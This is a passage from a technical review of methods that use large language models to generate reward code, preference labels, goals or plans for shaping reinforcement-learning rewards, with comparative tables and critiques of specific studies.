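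The second test environment was Housekeep, a simulated house in which a robot has to put five misplaced objects where people would keep them. ELLM asked the model a yes-or-no question about each pair of object and location. The model rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong locations but recognised only 50% to 88% of the right ones. Before any training on the real task, ELLM's agents placed more objects correctly than the comparison agents in three of the four rooms. The ELLM agents' success rates were much higher in the two rooms where the model recognised more than 85% of the right locations than in the other two. Each object has only a few right places, so a single wrong "no" can remove the only useful goal.

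ELLM uses these rewards in a separate phase, before the agent sees the task's own reward. Du and colleagues then tried two ways to carry over what the agent had learned. Continuing to train the same agent worked in Housekeep but not in Crafter, where agents often forgot even how to move around and interact with objects. In Crafter, it worked better to train a new agent on the task reward alone and let the old agent choose half of the new agent's exploratory actions. This also avoids the question of policy invariance, because the language model's goals affect only where the new agent explores. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven Crafter tasks.

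At 0.02 seconds per query, a run of five million steps without stored answers would spend about 27 hours waiting for replies and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues shared stored answers between runs, and by the end of their experiments a new run needed almost no queries.

### Putting the goals in order

A list of goals doesn't tell the agent that the key has to come before the door. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024), in *Words as Beacons*, had a language model look at the full map at the start of an episode and list subgoals in order. The agent receives one subgoal at a time, as an extra input, and moves on to the next when it achieves the current one. Each subgoal earns a bonus of

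$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{t_g}{t_{max}}\right)$$

where t_g is the number of steps the agent took to achieve it, t_max is the episode's time limit, and α sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is not potential-based, but the agent can collect it only once per subgoal. The greater danger is a subgoal that the agent cannot achieve, such as a position inside a wall, because the agent then never receives the ones after it.

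The experiments compared three open models (Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and DeepSeek Coder 33B) on six MiniGrid maps. Llama's subgoals usually gave the best results, but the form of the subgoal mattered more than the choice of model. Agents learned well when the subgoal was an object, encoded with the same numbers as in their observations. They did worse when the subgoal was a position relative to the agent. On one large map they struggled even when every position was correct, because walls often blocked the direct route. According to the abstract, agents learned 30 to 200 times faster than with two earlier methods, in which a second network learns from scratch to set the goals.

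However, most of these agents never trained on subgoals produced by a language model. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues queried each model on a sample of maps, measured its error rate against correct answers, and then trained agents on correct subgoals with errors added at the same rate. This saves many thousands of queries but requires a source of correct subgoals. The subgoals also came from a view of the whole map, while the agent sees only a 7×7 window. The speed-up therefore shows how useful a mostly correct guide can be, but it is weaker evidence for the benefit of asking a language model when no other source of subgoals exists.

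### Low-level plans and subgoal plans

*Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) uses the models' own plans and compares two kinds. A low-level plan lists every action, such as "turn left" or "move forward". A subgoal plan lists only the stages, such as getting the key and opening the door. Both kinds produce a guide plan, which determines where the agent receives extra reward.

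They asked for low-level plans on three small MiniGrid maps: DoorKey, an empty room, and a room with lava between the agent and the goal. In the DoorKey prompt, the 3×3 interior of the map looks like this, with the agent facing left:

```
unseen   door   unseen
key      wall   unseen
agent    wall   goal
```

The shortest solution has 11 actions. The agent turns right to face the key, picks it up, moves forward twice, turns right, opens the door, moves forward twice, turns right again and moves forward twice to the goal. It has to cross all three tiles marked "unseen", and nothing in the prompt indicates that these are empty floor. A model might fail partly for this reason, in addition to any weakness in planning.

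Bhambri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B, with three runs each. When asked for the whole low-level plan at once, the models produced a valid one in only two of the twelve combinations of model and task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each produced a valid five-action plan for the empty room.

The second set-up added a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed action is possible in the current state. The model suggests one action at a time. If the action is possible, the program carries it out and describes the new state. If not, the model gets an explanation, such as that it cannot pick up the key without facing it, and has to choose again. On these maps, a model had up to 30 steps and up to ten corrections per step. The table gives the average length of the plans that reached the goal this way:

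| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 20 | 4.3 | 13 | 15.7 |
| Room with lava | 16 | 13.3 | none | 20 |
| DoorKey | 15.2 | none | none | none |

The paper reports that all four models solved the lava task, but its table has no plan for Claude Haiku. According to the table, the verifier raised the number of successful combinations from two to eight, or to nine if the text is right. The reward listed for the DoorKey plan also doesn't fit the paper's 100-step limit. It fits a limit of 250, MiniGrid's default for a map of this size, so the plan length is probably correct.

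This kind of verifier can reject impossible actions but not pointless ones. Turning left and then right is always possible, and several models repeated such moves until they ran out of steps. GPT-3.5's plans for the empty room grew from 5 actions to 20 when it chose the actions one at a time.

### When checking each step made plans worse

The tasks for subgoal plans were longer. In Household, a robot has to fetch a key, charge itself and get through a door. In Mario, the player has to go down a tube, collect two keys and climb a ladder that breaks after one use. In Minecraft, the player has to turn wood into a plank and a stick, then a ladder. The prompt described each task in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems that lists what every action requires and what it changes. For example, the Mario file allows the action `go_up_the_ladder` only after the player has both keys.

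Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B have results for every task, both when asked for the whole plan at once and when choosing one subgoal at a time with a verifier. The figures are the average share of subgoals reached in three runs:

| Task | Claude Haiku, whole plan | Claude Haiku, step by step | Llama 3 8B, whole plan | Llama 3 8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 100% | 47% | 73% | 20% |
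| Mario | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Minecraft | 100% | 75% | 67% | 50% |

Checking each step with the verifier lowered the result in five of these six comparisons and did not change it in the sixth. GPT-3.5 also did slightly worse with the verifier in Household. The exception was GPT-4o in Minecraft, which had no usable plan without the verifier and reached every subgoal with it. Otherwise, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o reached no more than about a quarter of the subgoals on any task. Oddly, GPT-4o did much worse than an eight-billion-parameter model. With only three runs per cell, a problem with the required output format could explain this as well as poor planning could.

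Bhambri and colleagues suspect that some models are better at writing a whole plan than at choosing one step at a time. But their whole plans had no verifier and their step-by-step plans always had one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of planning step by step. A fairer test of the verifier would run it on a complete plan, give the model the first impossible step and prompt it for a new version. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates are out of date.

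### From a plan to a shaping reward

Bhambri and colleagues defined a different potential for each kind of plan. For a low-level plan, Φ(s, a) is positive if the plan contains action a in state s, and the agent receives this potential as look-back advice. For a subgoal plan, φ(s) is the number of the plan's subgoals that hold in state s.

A low-level plan gives frequent guidance, but it is specific to one map. If the key moves to another tile, most of the states listed in the plan no longer occur, but the number of subgoals achieved still means the same thing.

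With complete low-level plans, PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, learned DoorKey in far fewer episodes than without shaping. The plans helped less in the lava room, and they didn't help in the empty room, probably because that task is so easy. Incomplete low-level plans didn't help. But in the longer tasks, agents learned faster even when the plan contained just one of the four or five subgoals, and complete subgoal plans helped much more.

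A plausible explanation for this difference is that an incomplete action plan rewards a few exact moves that may not reach the goal, while a single correct subgoal, such as having the key, raises the potential of every later state in which it still holds. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the two kinds of plan were never tested on the same task. The low-level plans guided PPO and A2C on small MiniGrid maps, and the subgoal plans guided Q-learning on the other three tasks.

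Part of the speed-up in the subgoal experiments may come from the way the agents' randomness was reduced rather than from the shaping reward. The agents started by acting entirely at random, and this randomness fell by 0.5% whenever an agent achieved a subgoal from the plan and by 5% whenever it reached the final goal. If the agents without a plan followed the same rule, they kept acting at random until they first reached the goal, while the others could begin to use what they had learned much earlier. Testing agents that received no shaping reward but still became less random at each subgoal would separate the two effects.

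The paper also writes the subgoal reward as φ(s′) − φ(s), without the discount factor, although the agents learned with γ = 0.99. Without that factor, policy invariance is no longer guaranteed. The omission probably did little harm here because most subgoals in these tasks are permanent, like making a plank.

In *STO-RL*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) also found that their method remained effective when the language model's plans contained errors. Each plan is a sequence of subgoals that determines the shaping rewards added to a stored dataset, and the agent learns entirely from that dataset. On four sparse-reward benchmarks, it learned faster and succeeded more often than other methods that learn from stored data with goals or subgoals.

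### What the language model adds when the rules are known

Bhambri and colleagues' verifier needs information about which actions are possible in every state. A program with that information can usually find a plan without a language model. The DoorKey map above has nine tiles, four directions and three main stages (no key, key in hand, door open), so there are at most about 100 states. A simple search that tries every possible action in each state would find the 11-step plan almost instantly.

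The same objection applies to the subgoal plans. The prompts already contained the complete rules, and ordinary planning programs easily solve PDDL problems of this size. In Mario, someone could build the same reward directly from the file without even using a planner, because every action in the file is a required step and the potential only counts how many subgoals the agent has achieved.

Bhambri and colleagues grant that a planning program could produce the subgoal plan, but argue that such programs work only in a narrow set of domains, while language models apply much more widely. They also note that a language model can draft the rules from a description in ordinary language, so nobody has to write them by hand.

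The second argument is more convincing. It suggests asking the model for the rules and leaving the planning to a program. But the plans then depend on the accuracy of the rules, which the experiments didn't measure. In the Household file, for example, the robot can charge only after it has opened the door, while the paper's description of the task lists charging before the door. If the description gives the true order, a plan could pass the verifier with two steps reversed. A potential that only counts subgoals would still work despite this mistake, but an agent that receives its subgoals one at a time could get stuck.

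The first argument applies to tasks whose rules nobody can write down. Those tasks also have no verifier of this kind, so the relevant results are the ones obtained without it. Two of the twelve low-level plans were valid, and the subgoal plans ranged from complete to unusable. Even these results came from prompts that contained the rules, so the models' ability to order the subgoals from common sense alone remains untested.

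### Plans as automata

An automaton is a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. One for DoorKey would have four stages:

```
start --(pick up key)--> has key --(open door)--> door open --(reach goal)--> done
```

An event that doesn't match an arrow leaves the stage unchanged, so the current stage records what the agent has done. This would solve a problem with the DoorKey scoring function shown earlier, which keeps a record of the open door for only five steps. If the first three stages had potentials of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the end of the episode had a potential of 0, an agent searching the second room would keep a potential of 0.2. As with any potential that uses history, the agent learns more easily if it can also observe the stage.

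*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) uses automata differently. Its system, LARL-RM, is for tasks in which the reward depends on a sequence of events and the agent doesn't know the rule for the reward. The agent tries to work it out as a reward machine, an automaton that also gives a reward for each move between stages. Many reward machines could explain the agent's early experience, and the language model's plan reduces the number of candidates.

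In their example, a car has to go to one intersection, turn right and continue to a second, while obeying traffic lights and avoiding pedestrians. The system works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5, prompted to act as an expert on American traffic rules, describes how to make the turn step by step.
2. Further prompts translate the steps into events that the program can detect, such as a green light or the absence of a car, and then into an automaton.
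3. The automaton acts as a filter. It accepts the event sequences that might earn a reward and rejects those that should not.
4. A logic solver looks for the smallest reward machine that fits both the filter and the agent's experience, first with one stage, then with two, and so on.
5. If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the automaton rejects, the automaton must be wrong. The system adds this counterexample to the prompt and asks for a new one.

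After a fixed number of requests, LARL-RM discards any automaton that is still wrong and continues without it. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues could therefore prove that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy if the episodes are long enough, however bad the model's answers are. LARL-RM adds no reward of its own, so it doesn't need potential-based shaping to preserve the task.

In two versions of the driving task, agents with the automaton learned about 30% faster, on average over five runs. In the second version, the car could take any route, but one of GPT-3.5's automata wrongly required it to pass through the first intersection. The system found and repaired the error, and the agent still learned faster than without help. When the researchers switched off repairs in the first version, an incorrect automaton could make learning slower than having no automaton.

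The repairs have a limitation that doesn't show up in these small tasks. The system can discover that an automaton is too strict only after the agent earns a reward that the automaton rules out. On a large DoorKey map, the agent may never succeed during training, and a wrong automaton would then stay in place.

### Subtasks with a measure of progress

A reward given only when a subgoal is completed can still be sparse. A robot arm may need many precise movements before it grasps an object, and a reward for the grasp gives no guidance until then. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the model for a plan and a measure of progress within each subtask.

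Their system, PRM4RL, gets everything from GPT-4o in a single reply. The prompt describes the environment as a set of Python classes. The model returns a list of subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object", a function that identifies the current subtask from the state, and a function that measures progress within it from 0 to 1. The potential is the number of completed subtasks plus the progress on the current one:

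$$\phi(s) = k(s) + p_k(s)$$

If the robot has finished two subtasks and is 40% of the way through the third, φ = 2.4. The agent receives a reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s), plus a bonus when it completes the whole task. It also gets an encoded description of its current subtask as input.

PRM4RL outperformed the comparison methods on almost all the tasks tested from Meta-World and ManiSkill, another robot simulator. Its largest gains were on taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, where it succeeded nearly 100% of the time and the comparison methods less than 15%. One of these methods was labelled ELLM, but it was a new version that gave a reward for each completed subtask and used PRM4RL's function to detect the agent's current subtask. The comparison is therefore good evidence that measuring progress within subtasks helps, but it does not test the original ELLM.

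PRM4RL also directly tests the potential-based form. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues rewarded the agent with the progress score itself at every step, the success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept increasing. The agent was apparently learning to stay in high-scoring states without finishing the task. Training was stable when they used the same progress function as a potential.

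The generated code that the paper prints, for picking up an object and moving it to a goal, has an error in every subtask:

| Subtask | What the code does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move to object | Compares two distances that are equal until the object moves | Progress stays at 0 while the hand approaches |
| Grasp object | Measures the height of the hand, not of the object | Lowering the hand to grasp the object reduces progress |
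| Move to goal | Divides the distance to the goal by the distance the object has moved so far | Progress is hugely negative just after the robot lifts the object |
| Release object | Sets total progress to 1 | The potential drops from almost 3 when the object arrives |

The third error is the most serious. If the robot has lifted the object by 1 cm and the goal is 30 cm away, the potential is 2 + (1 − 30/1) = −27. A moment earlier the potential was above 1, so the robot loses about 28 points for a successful grasp. An agent would hardly learn to pick anything up with this function, so the code used in the experiments was presumably different. The last error would make holding the object just short of the goal earn more per step than delivering it, which would produce the same behaviour seen when agents received the progress score directly.

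The plan seems to be useful for more than the reward. Without the description of the current subtask, agents learned more slowly and did much worse on tasks they had not trained on. For example, an agent trained to turn a tap kept more of its ability when tested on closing a drawer or pressing a button if it received these descriptions. The short "verb + noun" format may explain this, since "move to object" can describe the first stage of many tasks.

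## Choosing between code, preferences, goals and plans

Code, preferences and goals can each produce a potential function, so an experimenter can swap one for another without changing the rest of the training. Zhang and colleagues did this with BK-Code, BK-Pref and BK-Goal. Other comparisons cover more ways of using a language model, and their results partly conflict on which is best.

### Three potentials in one training set-up

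Zhang and colleagues require that the queries to the language model not depend on a live training run, that the prompts not name a task, and that the extra reward not change which policies are best.

The researchers collected the trajectories by saving 50 episodes of an RND agent's play every 500,000 steps. In MiniGrid, this agent never had a key or a purple object as its target. In Crafter, it played the original game, which rewards each achievement. The test tasks there were single achievements, so the agent had already practised them. Only the MiniGrid results test whether the knowledge transfers to new targets.

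In the four main MiniGrid tests, the agent had to go to a particular object on a map with distractors. BabyAI's usual maps are 5 to 8 tiles across, which can be easy for exploration methods, so Zhang and colleagues enlarged them to between 20 and 30 tiles. They ran each method five times with PPO. The baselines were two novelty bonuses, RND and NovelD, and two methods that measure novelty from text descriptions, Lang-ND and L-NovelD.

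All three potentials generally beat these baselines on both familiar and held-out targets. The two text-based baselines did better than the others. When the agent had to visit two objects in sequence, the baselines hardly learned the task, but agents with the potentials could solve it. BK-Code may have been less stable on some of the new task types because a mistaken rule in a program affects every state the rule covers, while a few mistaken labels among 2,000 have less influence on a learned score.

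On the MiniGrid tasks, the potentials also worked with data from a random policy, which suggests that they did not depend on data from a policy that could already find the right places.

The costs differed more than the learning curves:

| | Code | Preferences | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 50 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Total cost with GPT-4 in 2024 | $18 | $90 | $54 |
| Cost per call | $0.36 | $0.045 | $0.11 |
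| Training time for one run | 6.6 hours | 6.7 hours | 25.4 hours |

The training times are for one task on a 30-tile map, where RND took 13.2 hours. Goals saved a one-time $36 compared with preferences but added almost 19 hours to every run, or about 94 hours over five runs. With GPT-3.5, none of the three forms cost more than $1.50, so for most projects the training time matters more than the price of the answers.

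The study has no random or hand-written potential as a control. A random potential would show how much of the gain comes from shaping alone, which matters because even entirely wrong labels eventually helped Müller and Kudenko's agents. A simple hand-written one, such as a score for whether any object is in view, would show whether these tasks need a language model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues included a hand-written reward in their MiniGrid experiments, although their generated rewards are not potentials.

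The comparison also omits PPO without any bonus. All four baselines add a reward for novelty, and a badly weighted RND bonus ruined learning on the smallest DoorKey map, where plain PPO learned easily. Beating these baselines is therefore weaker evidence than beating plain PPO would be.

### Preferences against four alternatives

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared a wider set of methods. They trained agents on a generated reward alone, with no reward from the task, and ran each method ten times in four settings: web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and three Meta-World robot tasks. The reward came from one of four sources:

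- preference labels, fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula
- reward code
- the similarity between an observation and a description of the goal
- a score from 0 to 5 that the model gave directly

A fifth method had no reward and no trained agent. GPT-4o simply chose every action.

Preference labels were the only source that produced a useful reward in all four settings. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web pages, where episodes are short, but fell far behind in NetHack. Similarity was the worst overall. When GPT-4o chose the actions itself, it matched the preference-trained agents only on the web pages. That result is out of date because current models are much stronger agents, but using a model this way still requires a model call for every action.

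Code did well only where it had symbolic features to read. A follow-up on the robot tasks shows what else it needed. All the code in this table came from GPT-4o:

| What the code could read | Extra help in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | None | 0% |
| Camera images | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Robot's position data | None | 5% |
| Robot's position data | Knowledge of how the environment works | 76% |

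Preference labels from PaliGemma, a much smaller open model, reached 72% from images without any such help. The gap between code and preferences therefore disappears once the prompt contains enough information about the environment. The main comparison may also have put code at a disadvantage because the printed prompts for the web pages, Wordle and NetHack ask for code that "will help make progress towards the goal" and don't mention a reward function.

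The results behind the 72% probably varied widely between tasks. The preference reward led to only 15% success at sweeping an object into a hole. If the 72% is an average over the three robot tasks with the same model, success on the other two must have been close to 100%.

The labels for the robot tasks also seem to have come from judging each image separately, which is simpler than comparing them. The printed prompt contains a question about whether the first image satisfies the task, followed by the same question about the second. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that yes-or-no labels did about as well as ranked pairs in NetHack. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of a related field, cites that finding when discussing whether researchers could keep the benefits of preferences without the extra complexity.

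Two further results suggest that preference scores might make good potentials. In Wordle, the learned scores correlated almost perfectly with the return that a near-optimal player could expect. In a small grid world, they marked picking up the key and opening the door as important steps. The ideal potential, V\*, has both properties. But Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues used the scores directly as rewards and did not test them as potentials.

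They also found a case where labels collected in advance failed. In NetHack, they removed Motif's division by message counts and instead showed the model two sequences of observations, with a prompt that discouraged repetition. This worked about as well as counting, but only if the labels came from the agent's current experience and the reward took recent history into account. With labels from older data, performance collapsed. BK-Pref also uses labels collected in advance, but its performance did not collapse. Its potential-based form may explain the difference, because it already prevents the agent from gaining extra reward by repeating an event, so the labels don't have to discourage repetition.

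Direct scores have had mixed results on DoorKey too. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) had Llama 3.2 rate each new state of the 8×8 map from 0 to 10 and added the rating to a novelty bonus. The average reward stayed near zero in one of three runs and reached 0.3 to 0.5 in the other two. With the novelty bonus alone, one run failed, one reached 0.2 to 0.4, and one exceeded 0.6. They conclude that the combination works better, but the results vary too much for three runs of each method to show that.

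### A comparison that favours code

Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, found the opposite order on Meta-World. They gave code a better chance. GPT-4.1 mini received a definition of the state and wrote four candidate rewards in each of five rounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled images for the preference method, RL-VLM-F. Each method had three runs per task. The last column averages the three tasks that Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues also used (opening a drawer, soccer, and sweeping into a hole):

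| Source of reward | Seven Meta-World tasks | Three shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Eureka | 75.5% | 95.3% |
| Code, Text2Reward | 74.2% | 96.2% |
| The task's own sparse reward | 69.6% | 86.7% |
| Image preferences, RL-VLM-F | 56.8% | 79.3% |
| Ratings of images | 37.0% | 68.2% |
| Similarity to the goal description | 4.8% | 0.4% |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Preferences scored 72% on the shared tasks in one study and 79.3% in the other. Code scored between 0% and 96.2%, depending mostly on whether the model was given an explanation of the state and a chance to revise its code. Both studies ranked similarity last.

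The sparse-reward baseline beat image preferences and came within six points of code, so on several of these tasks an agent doesn't need a model's help. The exception was peg insertion, where the sparse reward never led to success and Eureka's code reached a 66.7% success rate.

Preferences beat both code methods on three other tasks, which involved folding cloth, straightening a rope and carrying water. A short program can easily measure how far a drawer is open, but the shape of a cloth is harder to capture in a few numbers.

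Ni and colleagues' system uses both code and preferences. It keeps the candidate program that agrees most often with a set of preference labels, so it doesn't have to train an agent to test each one. It then adds a score learned from preferences between short videos. On the seven Meta-World tasks, the code alone averaged 83.4%, the learned score alone 59.0%, and the two together 99.0%. The system needed 500 labels per Meta-World task, compared with 5,000 for RL-VLM-F, and its model calls cost an average of $0.37 per run.

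When labeling pairs of videos, the model preferred the one with more progress in 51.5% of pairs, chose wrongly in 15.0% and gave no preference in the rest, so 77% of its definite answers were right. Letting the model decline to answer seems useful, because the system leaves out pairs without a preference when it trains the learned score.

### A prescribed structure on hospital data

A prompt can also fix the structure of the code in advance. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) did this for three intensive-care problems: treating sepsis, setting a ventilator and choosing a dialysis dose. Its agents learned entirely from hospital records of between 857 and 7,501 patients per problem.

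The system, medR, first has a language model select the most relevant measurements, such as blood pressure and lactate. The model then writes code for a potential with a fixed form:

$$\Phi(s,t) = \delta(t)\sum_f \omega_f\, S_f\, U_f$$

For each measurement f, S_f scores how healthy the value is, U_f falls as the reading gets older, and ω_f is a weight. The factor δ(t) shrinks over time, so early recovery counts for more. The agent's reward is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t) minus a penalty for the treatment. The system generates 20 candidates and picks one based on how well that candidate's rewards correlate with survival, fresh data and efficient treatment in the records.

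For comparison, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max each wrote a reward function in one pass from a task description and a list of measurements. Another baseline had a smaller model assign rewards directly to the steps of each patient's record. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better:

| Source of reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |
| Code by GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
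| Code by Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| Direct rewards by GPT-OSS-20B | −17.9 | −20.7 | −39.0 |
| Hand-written step-by-step reward | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |

medR did better than directly written code on all three problems, even though an older model wrote its potential. The advantage is clearest for sepsis. For ventilation, its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of GPT-5's code, and for dialysis all the intervals overlap widely. On sepsis, the hand-written reward was about as good as medR.

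Xu and colleagues estimated the scores from past records, not by treating patients, and gave more weight to cases where clinicians had acted as the policy would. The rewards came from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model. medR also used statistics about the data and selected from 20 candidates, while the direct code came from a single attempt. The experiment supports giving the model a structure and selecting among its answers, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of a potential.

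medR is not an example of safe shaping either. It has no separate task reward, so the total reward for a stay of T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) minus the treatment costs. If the potential were zero at the end, as policy invariance requires, the best policy would be to treat as little as possible. The final potential is therefore the objective itself. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the treatment cost breaks policy invariance, which they intended as a way to discourage over-treatment.

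### A decision guide

None of these comparisons includes the guide plans from Bhambri and colleagues' experiments, so the last row of this table rests on separate evidence.

| Form | What it needs | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Symbolic state, with an explanation of every field | Few model calls and almost no extra training time | The code misreads a field, or no short program can measure progress |
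| Preferences | Captions or images of stored situations | Hundreds to thousands of labels and a small network to train | The model cannot see the relevant difference, or favours one position in the prompt |
| Goals | A captioner that runs throughout training | A moderate number of calls but slow training | Similar wording earns reward for the wrong event, or the model omits a necessary goal |
| Plans | A way to detect each step, plus the environment's rules if a verifier is to check the plan | One or more calls per task, or per map for low-level plans | A step is impossible, missing or out of order |

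Code is the best first choice when the state is symbolic and someone can explain it. Generating code takes little compute, and a person can read it before training. Code was unstable in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason to generate several versions, and doing so still takes little compute.

Preferences work well for images and anything else that is easier to recognise than to measure, but poorly when the right answer depends on exact counting. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), several Qwen2.5 models labelled trajectories badly in a grid world called Darkroom because they miscounted visits to the goal. GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 test pairs correctly, and in the sample answer it wrote a short Python program to do so. A program that can compare trajectories can usually compute the potential as well.

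Goals make the most sense in open-ended games like Crafter, where the useful things to do keep changing and a reliable captioner already exists. Without a reliable captioner, preferences can provide similar guidance in about a quarter of the training time.

Plans are worth requesting when the order of the steps matters and nobody has the complete rules that an ordinary planning program would need.

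For DoorKey, this suggests using code that tracks the agent's current stage, like the automaton shown earlier. A designer unsure which of several versions to use could apply Ni and colleagues' method, collecting a few hundred preference labels on stored trajectories and keeping the version that agrees with the most labels.

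## How model size and training affect the answers

Reward code is a good first choice for DoorKey only if the model can write it correctly, and in 2023 and 2024 models differed greatly in this ability. Today even small models write code that runs, but models still differ in how often their code helps an agent learn. Size is only one of several possible reasons for this difference.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

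The models in these experiments are long out of date, so the results are mostly useful as history. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with GPT-3.5, a weaker and much cheaper model than GPT-4. BK-Code's performance dropped most, and GPT-3.5 more often wrote code with runtime errors. BK-Pref and BK-Goal worked almost as well in MiniGrid as they had with GPT-4. Their performance dropped more on a crafting task in Crafter, perhaps because GPT-3.5 understood that game less well.

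The researchers also tried the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which could not write valid code for the task. The preferences and goals it produced were only slightly worse than those from the GPT models, and agents trained with them still solved the task.

When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in Eureka, performance fell, but the rewards still beat the expert-written ones on most of the Isaac Gym tasks. Eureka generates candidate rewards in batches of 16, which probably helped.

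Preferences also depend on the model when the environment requires more specialised knowledge. For Motif, Klissarov and colleagues had Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters label NetHack messages, then trained agents to reach the third dungeon level. Agents succeeded more often with labels from larger models. The three models belong to one family and were released together, so the comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well, but it covers only one task.

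Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested reward code written by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on the same robot tasks. Giving the models an explanation of the environment raised the success of GPT-4o's code from 5% to 76%, but of Llama's only from 0% to 10%, so a good description is not enough if the model can't turn it into code. PaliGemma has only three billion parameters, but its preference labels did about as well as the code GPT-4o wrote with the explanation.

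### Why code depends more on the model

A modest difference in accuracy between models can become a large difference between their scoring programs, because each program has to get many facts right at once. The DoorKey function shown earlier relies on perhaps ten, including the number for a door, the position of the state field and the tile that holds a carried object. If a model gets each fact right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right in 90% of programs. This falls to 60% at 95% accuracy per fact, and to 11% at 80%.

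Preference labels don't depend on each other in this way. BK-Pref fits its score to 2,000 answers, so one wrong answer has little effect. An unusable answer also has little effect, as in Motif, which searches each reply for a label, prompts the model again if it finds none, and drops the pair after a second failure. If the model instead has to write the reward function as code and fails to produce a working program, there is no reward function.

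The table shows how well averaging works in a simplified case. A model compares the same two kinds of situation many times, and the majority answer decides which is better. Each entry is the chance that the majority is right, assuming the model's errors are independent.

| Chance that one label is right | 1 label | 101 labels | 1,001 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
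| 45% | 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |

A weak model can therefore produce a good score if it is right slightly more often than wrong. The model in the last row is wrong slightly more often than right, so collecting more labels makes the mistake almost certain. A model can be wrong this often when it has a consistent bias, such as Llama 2's preference for longer messages, or when it misunderstands a rule of the game.

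The wording of the prompt also influences every label, so more labels would not have averaged out the effect of rewording the prompt in Motif's Oracle task.

Random ordering cancels a tendency to choose the second option, but no such trick removes a false belief about which situation is better.

Many errors in code are easy to detect. When a program crashes, it produces an error message, and the model can try again. Retries and tests can therefore make up for much of a model's weakness at writing code, provided it sometimes succeeds. Wrong preference labels are harder to catch because they look the same as correct ones.

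### Three recent models with the same prompt

Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the same prompt. It described the interface completely, including all seven actions, the meaning of every number in an observation and every extra field that the reward function could read. It also contained a few design rules, such as preferring one-time bonuses to repeated ones.

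The researchers tested each model on DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key in one room to open another. They made ten runs per combination, each with its own reward function. They trained one agent on the model's first function and another on a version that the model had refined after seeing results from short training runs. The table gives the average success rates over the last 100 episodes:

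| Model | DoorKey, first try | DoorKey, refined | KeyCorridor, first try | KeyCorridor, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Every first and final function passed the checks for syntax and correct use of the interface. None used an undocumented field or an invalid action number, which were recurring errors with an earlier, shorter prompt. A complete description seems to have removed these mistakes for all three models.

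The checks could not determine whether a function rewarded the right things. In KeyCorridor, for example, a bonus for picking up the key is valid code, but the key is in a side room, so an agent may rarely get far enough to earn the bonus.

DeepSeek produced 80 accepted functions and 29 rejected attempts, and all the rejections occurred during refinement. In 14 cases the program could not find a function in the reply. Another 11 attempts imported a module, which the prompt forbids. Three returned the wrong kind of result, and one used the NumPy library without loading it. The two Claude models had no rejections. DeepSeek was still the best of the three on DoorKey at the first try, so failing to follow the required format doesn't imply a poor understanding of the task.

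The results were more uneven than the averages show. On DoorKey, Haiku's average and standard deviation (41.8 points) are consistent with eight runs at about 99% and two near zero. Opus 5's are consistent with nine runs at 100% and one at 11%. A user who asks any of these models for a single DoorKey reward function will therefore usually get a good one, but occasionally a useless one.

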